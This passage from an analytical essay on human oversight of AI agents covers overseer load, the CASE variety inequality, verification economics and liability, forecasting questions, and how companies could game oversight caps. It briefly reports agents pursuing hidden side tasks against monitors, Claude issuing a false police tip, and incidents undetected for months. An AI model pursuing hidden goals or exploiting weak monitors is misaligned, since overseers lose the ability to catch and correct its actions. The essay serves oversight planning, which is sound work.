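Monitoring agents with a different model is only a partial solution. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on a software task while pursuing a side task, and a second model tried to detect the side task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A company whose agents already run on the strongest available model may have to choose between a monitor that shares their faults and a weaker one that is less able to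 interpret their actions. It could use both and send people anything that either flags, but they would then have more false alarms to review.

### Whether the CASE inequality can be measured

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a rule for how much help overseers need:

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisations, "variety" means the range of behaviours a system can produce. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. Telukunta and colleagues argue that agents' variety grows while people's stays fixed, so organisations have to amplify overseers' capacity through automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation and AI assistance. They would require this match even at the busiest moment,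 and block any deployment that fails to meet it.

They call this a testable condition, but their definitions don't yet support that. They first state it in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

entropy of oversight ≥ entropy of agents − entropy of agents once the state of oversight is known

The right-hand side is the information the two systems share, which can never exceed the entropy of either one, so the condition is always true. Even an overseer who decided every request by tossing a coin would satisfy it, because the coin shares no information with the agents and the right-hand side would be zero.

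The simpler version with gain is falsifiable, but it needs a unit for measuring variety. Take ten independent agents, each with ten equally likely actions. Together they have ten billion combinations, yet their entropy is only ten times that of one agent. Counting combinations makes human oversight look hopeless, much as Graicunas's formula did for management, while entropy suggests adding overseers in proportion to the number of agents. Telukunta and colleagues assume that variety grows combinatorially, which makes sense for agents that affect one another but not for agents that handle separate claims.

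A company could measure a more modest version by counting reviews and actions:

reviews people can complete per hour × actions per escalation ≥ actions per hour

In a year's time, the team in the first table will be able to complete 220 reviews an hour. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour and escalates once, the left side is 220 × 60 = 13,200 and the right side is 200 × 60 = 12,000, so the team narrowly passes. Dividing 12,000 by 13,200 gives 0.91, the same result as the load formula. This comparison can show whether people can keep up with their alerts, but not whether the alerts contain the failures.

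The framework is more useful on growth. Telukunta and colleagues describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox": the easier a company makes it to launch agents, the sooner their number exceeds what it can oversee. If agents share memory and tools, doubling their number from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs that could interfere with each other from 4,950 to 19,900.

Failures can also cause further failures. If each one causes k others on average, and k is below 1, a single original failure leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) failures in total. A rise in k from 0.2 to 0.6 doubles that total from 1.25 to 2.5. If escalations grow in proportion to failures, this doubling alone would cancel the halving assumed in the first projection.

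Telukunta and colleagues also propose giving agents more autonomy while their errors stay within a budget, and sending more decisions to people as the budget runs out. A target of 99.9% correct decisions allows 1,000 errors per million decisions. The idea is sensible, but it increases the overseers' work just when agents are performing badly, so a company would need spare reviewers. Undetected errors also don't count against the budget.

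### Why companies may let the load rise

A company may knowingly leave its overseers overloaded, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why. The cost of having an agent do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because verification depends on human time and on how soon mistakes become visible. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. In the paper's model, companies automate these tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk.

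An example with invented prices shows the incentive. Checking an output costs €5 and always reveals an error if there is one. The output has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost the company €200 and its customers €800. On average the check saves the company €2, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. But the check would save the company and its customers €10 together, twice what it costs.

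Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of capable overseers to shrink as well. When agents do the routine work, fewer junior employees get the practice that would make them expert reviewers. Experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. If this is right, a company that reports 10% more overseers might not have gained anyone who can recognise a subtle mistake.

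The argument is a theoretical model, and its assumption about verification is too pessimistic for some work. For example, proof-checking software has made verification cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues themselves think companies could gain an advantage by becoming good at verification, since customers will pay for results they can trust.

Their main answer to the incentive problem is liability. If the law makes the company in the example pay its customers' losses, the check saves it €10, so it is worth buying. Insurance could have a similar effect, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to charge more where oversight is poor. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guaranteed outcomes along with the work, an arrangement they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

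Liability works only if somebody discovers the harm and can trace it. Suppose customers notice a quarter of the errors and claim for those. The company's expected loss per unchecked output is then €4, half from its own losses and half from claims. That is less than the €5 check, so it stops checking again. Liability is likely to work best against failures that victims notice at once, such as a blocked ambulance, and worst against silent errors. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, unless it has enough insurance. Insurers would need records of past losses to set fair premiums, and few such records exist for AI agents.

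### Questions for forecasters

Nobody can settle a forecast of the average agent-to-overseer ratio, because nobody publishes the figures, but forecasters can still ask about the parts of the ratio. Each question below has a deadline of 31 December 2027.

| Question | Data source | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI time horizons keep growing this fast? | METR's latest estimate | The doubling time is 4 months or less |
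| Will the miss rate of a monitor in real use become public? | Reports by OpenAI or its outside assessors | A report gives the share missed out of at least 100 planted failures |
| Will companies discover unintended actions sooner? | Incident reports by OpenAI and Anthropic | The median delay is under 7 days for incidents discovered in 2027 |
| Will Waymo's ratio rise by about half? | Waymo's statements and regulatory filings | There are more than 65 vehicles per remote assistant on duty |

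A yes to the question about time horizons would support the tenfold growth in the projection but would not help estimate b. METR has already added longer tasks because its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Changing the tasks again could change the answer even if the models stayed the same, so the question should use whatever METR treats as its main estimate at the time.

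The question about monitors is the most informative because a monitor's miss rate determines how much of its multiplier is real. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may well measure miss rates, but publishing them could help an attacker, so someone may have measured them even if the answer is no.

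OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports in September 2026, could provide a series of data on discovery delays. Forecasters should cancel a question about the median delay if fewer than ten incidents have dates for both the action and its discovery. The Anthropic incidents with known dates went unnoticed for between 72 days and about seven months, so a median under a week would be a large change. But companies choose what to report, and could shorten the median by publishing more of the minor incidents they catch quickly.

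Only the Waymo question concerns a ratio of machines to people, which was about 43 in February. A rise in that ratio would not by itself mean more danger, because each car may request help less often. Forecasters should cancel this question too if Waymo publishes no new staff count.

### Indicators that compete with the ratio

If the aim is to predict harm, several other measures are closer to it than the ratio is.

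| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response delay | Time from a request to a person's decision | It stays short when reviewers approve without reading |
| Share of actions reviewed | Actions a person examined, divided by all actions | It can count a one-second click as a review |
| Time to detection | Time from a failure to its discovery | It leaves out failures that nobody has found |

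Response delay needs a clear starting point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order. A faster stop system would have made no difference to Claude's false police tip, because nobody had noticed it.

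The share of actions reviewed affects the time to detection in a way that managers can estimate. If reviewers examine a random sample of tasks:

mean days to first detection = 1 ÷ (failures per day × share reviewed × share of failures that reviewers catch)

A fleet of 100 agents that each finish 24 tasks a day, with one failure in 10,000 tasks, would produce an average of 0.24 failures a day. If people review 5% of the tasks and catch 60% of the failures they see, the first detection takes 139 days on average. Checking every task would cut this to seven days but require twenty times as many reviews. A good monitor could shorten the delay without a full review by directing people to suspicious tasks, provided it can detect this kind of failure.

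Planted failures solve the main problem with measuring time to detection, because the company knows when each one began and can count those that nobody found. However, obvious ones will make the team look better at detection than it is, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted failures.

A manager can calculate the ratio before deploying any agents, but a short pilot reduces this advantage over estimating load. A week with a few agents gives a first estimate of escalations and review time, which is enough to calculate a planned load. Neither the pilot nor the ratio captures rare surges or the effect of months of routine.

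### How a company could meet a cap in name only

Suppose a regulator limits companies to ten agents per overseer. The team in the first table will have 200 agents and 11 overseers in a year, so it will need nine more overseers. The company could bring the ratio to 10 on paper by giving the overseer title to nine employees who keep their existing jobs and spend half an hour of each eight-hour shift on oversight.

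Together, the nine new overseers add about 0.56 of a full-time person's attention. This reduces the load from 0.91 to 0.86, whereas nine full-time overseers would have reduced it to 0.5. California's limit on patients per nurse may have had a similar weakness.

The company could also reduce the number of agents counted. It could register a team of five agents as one system, or run most of them at night if the regulator checks only during the day. It could also appoint overseers who may approve actions but cannot stop an agent. A loosely written rule might allow all of this.

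A cap would be harder to evade if it counted the hours people actually spend on oversight, applied at the busiest hour, and excluded anyone without the power to stop an agent. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving named roles the right to override agents and timing interventions in quarterly drills. A regulator could order these drills without notice and plant failures in them. An overseer who has the title but neither the time nor the access would probably miss a failure or be unable to stop the agent.
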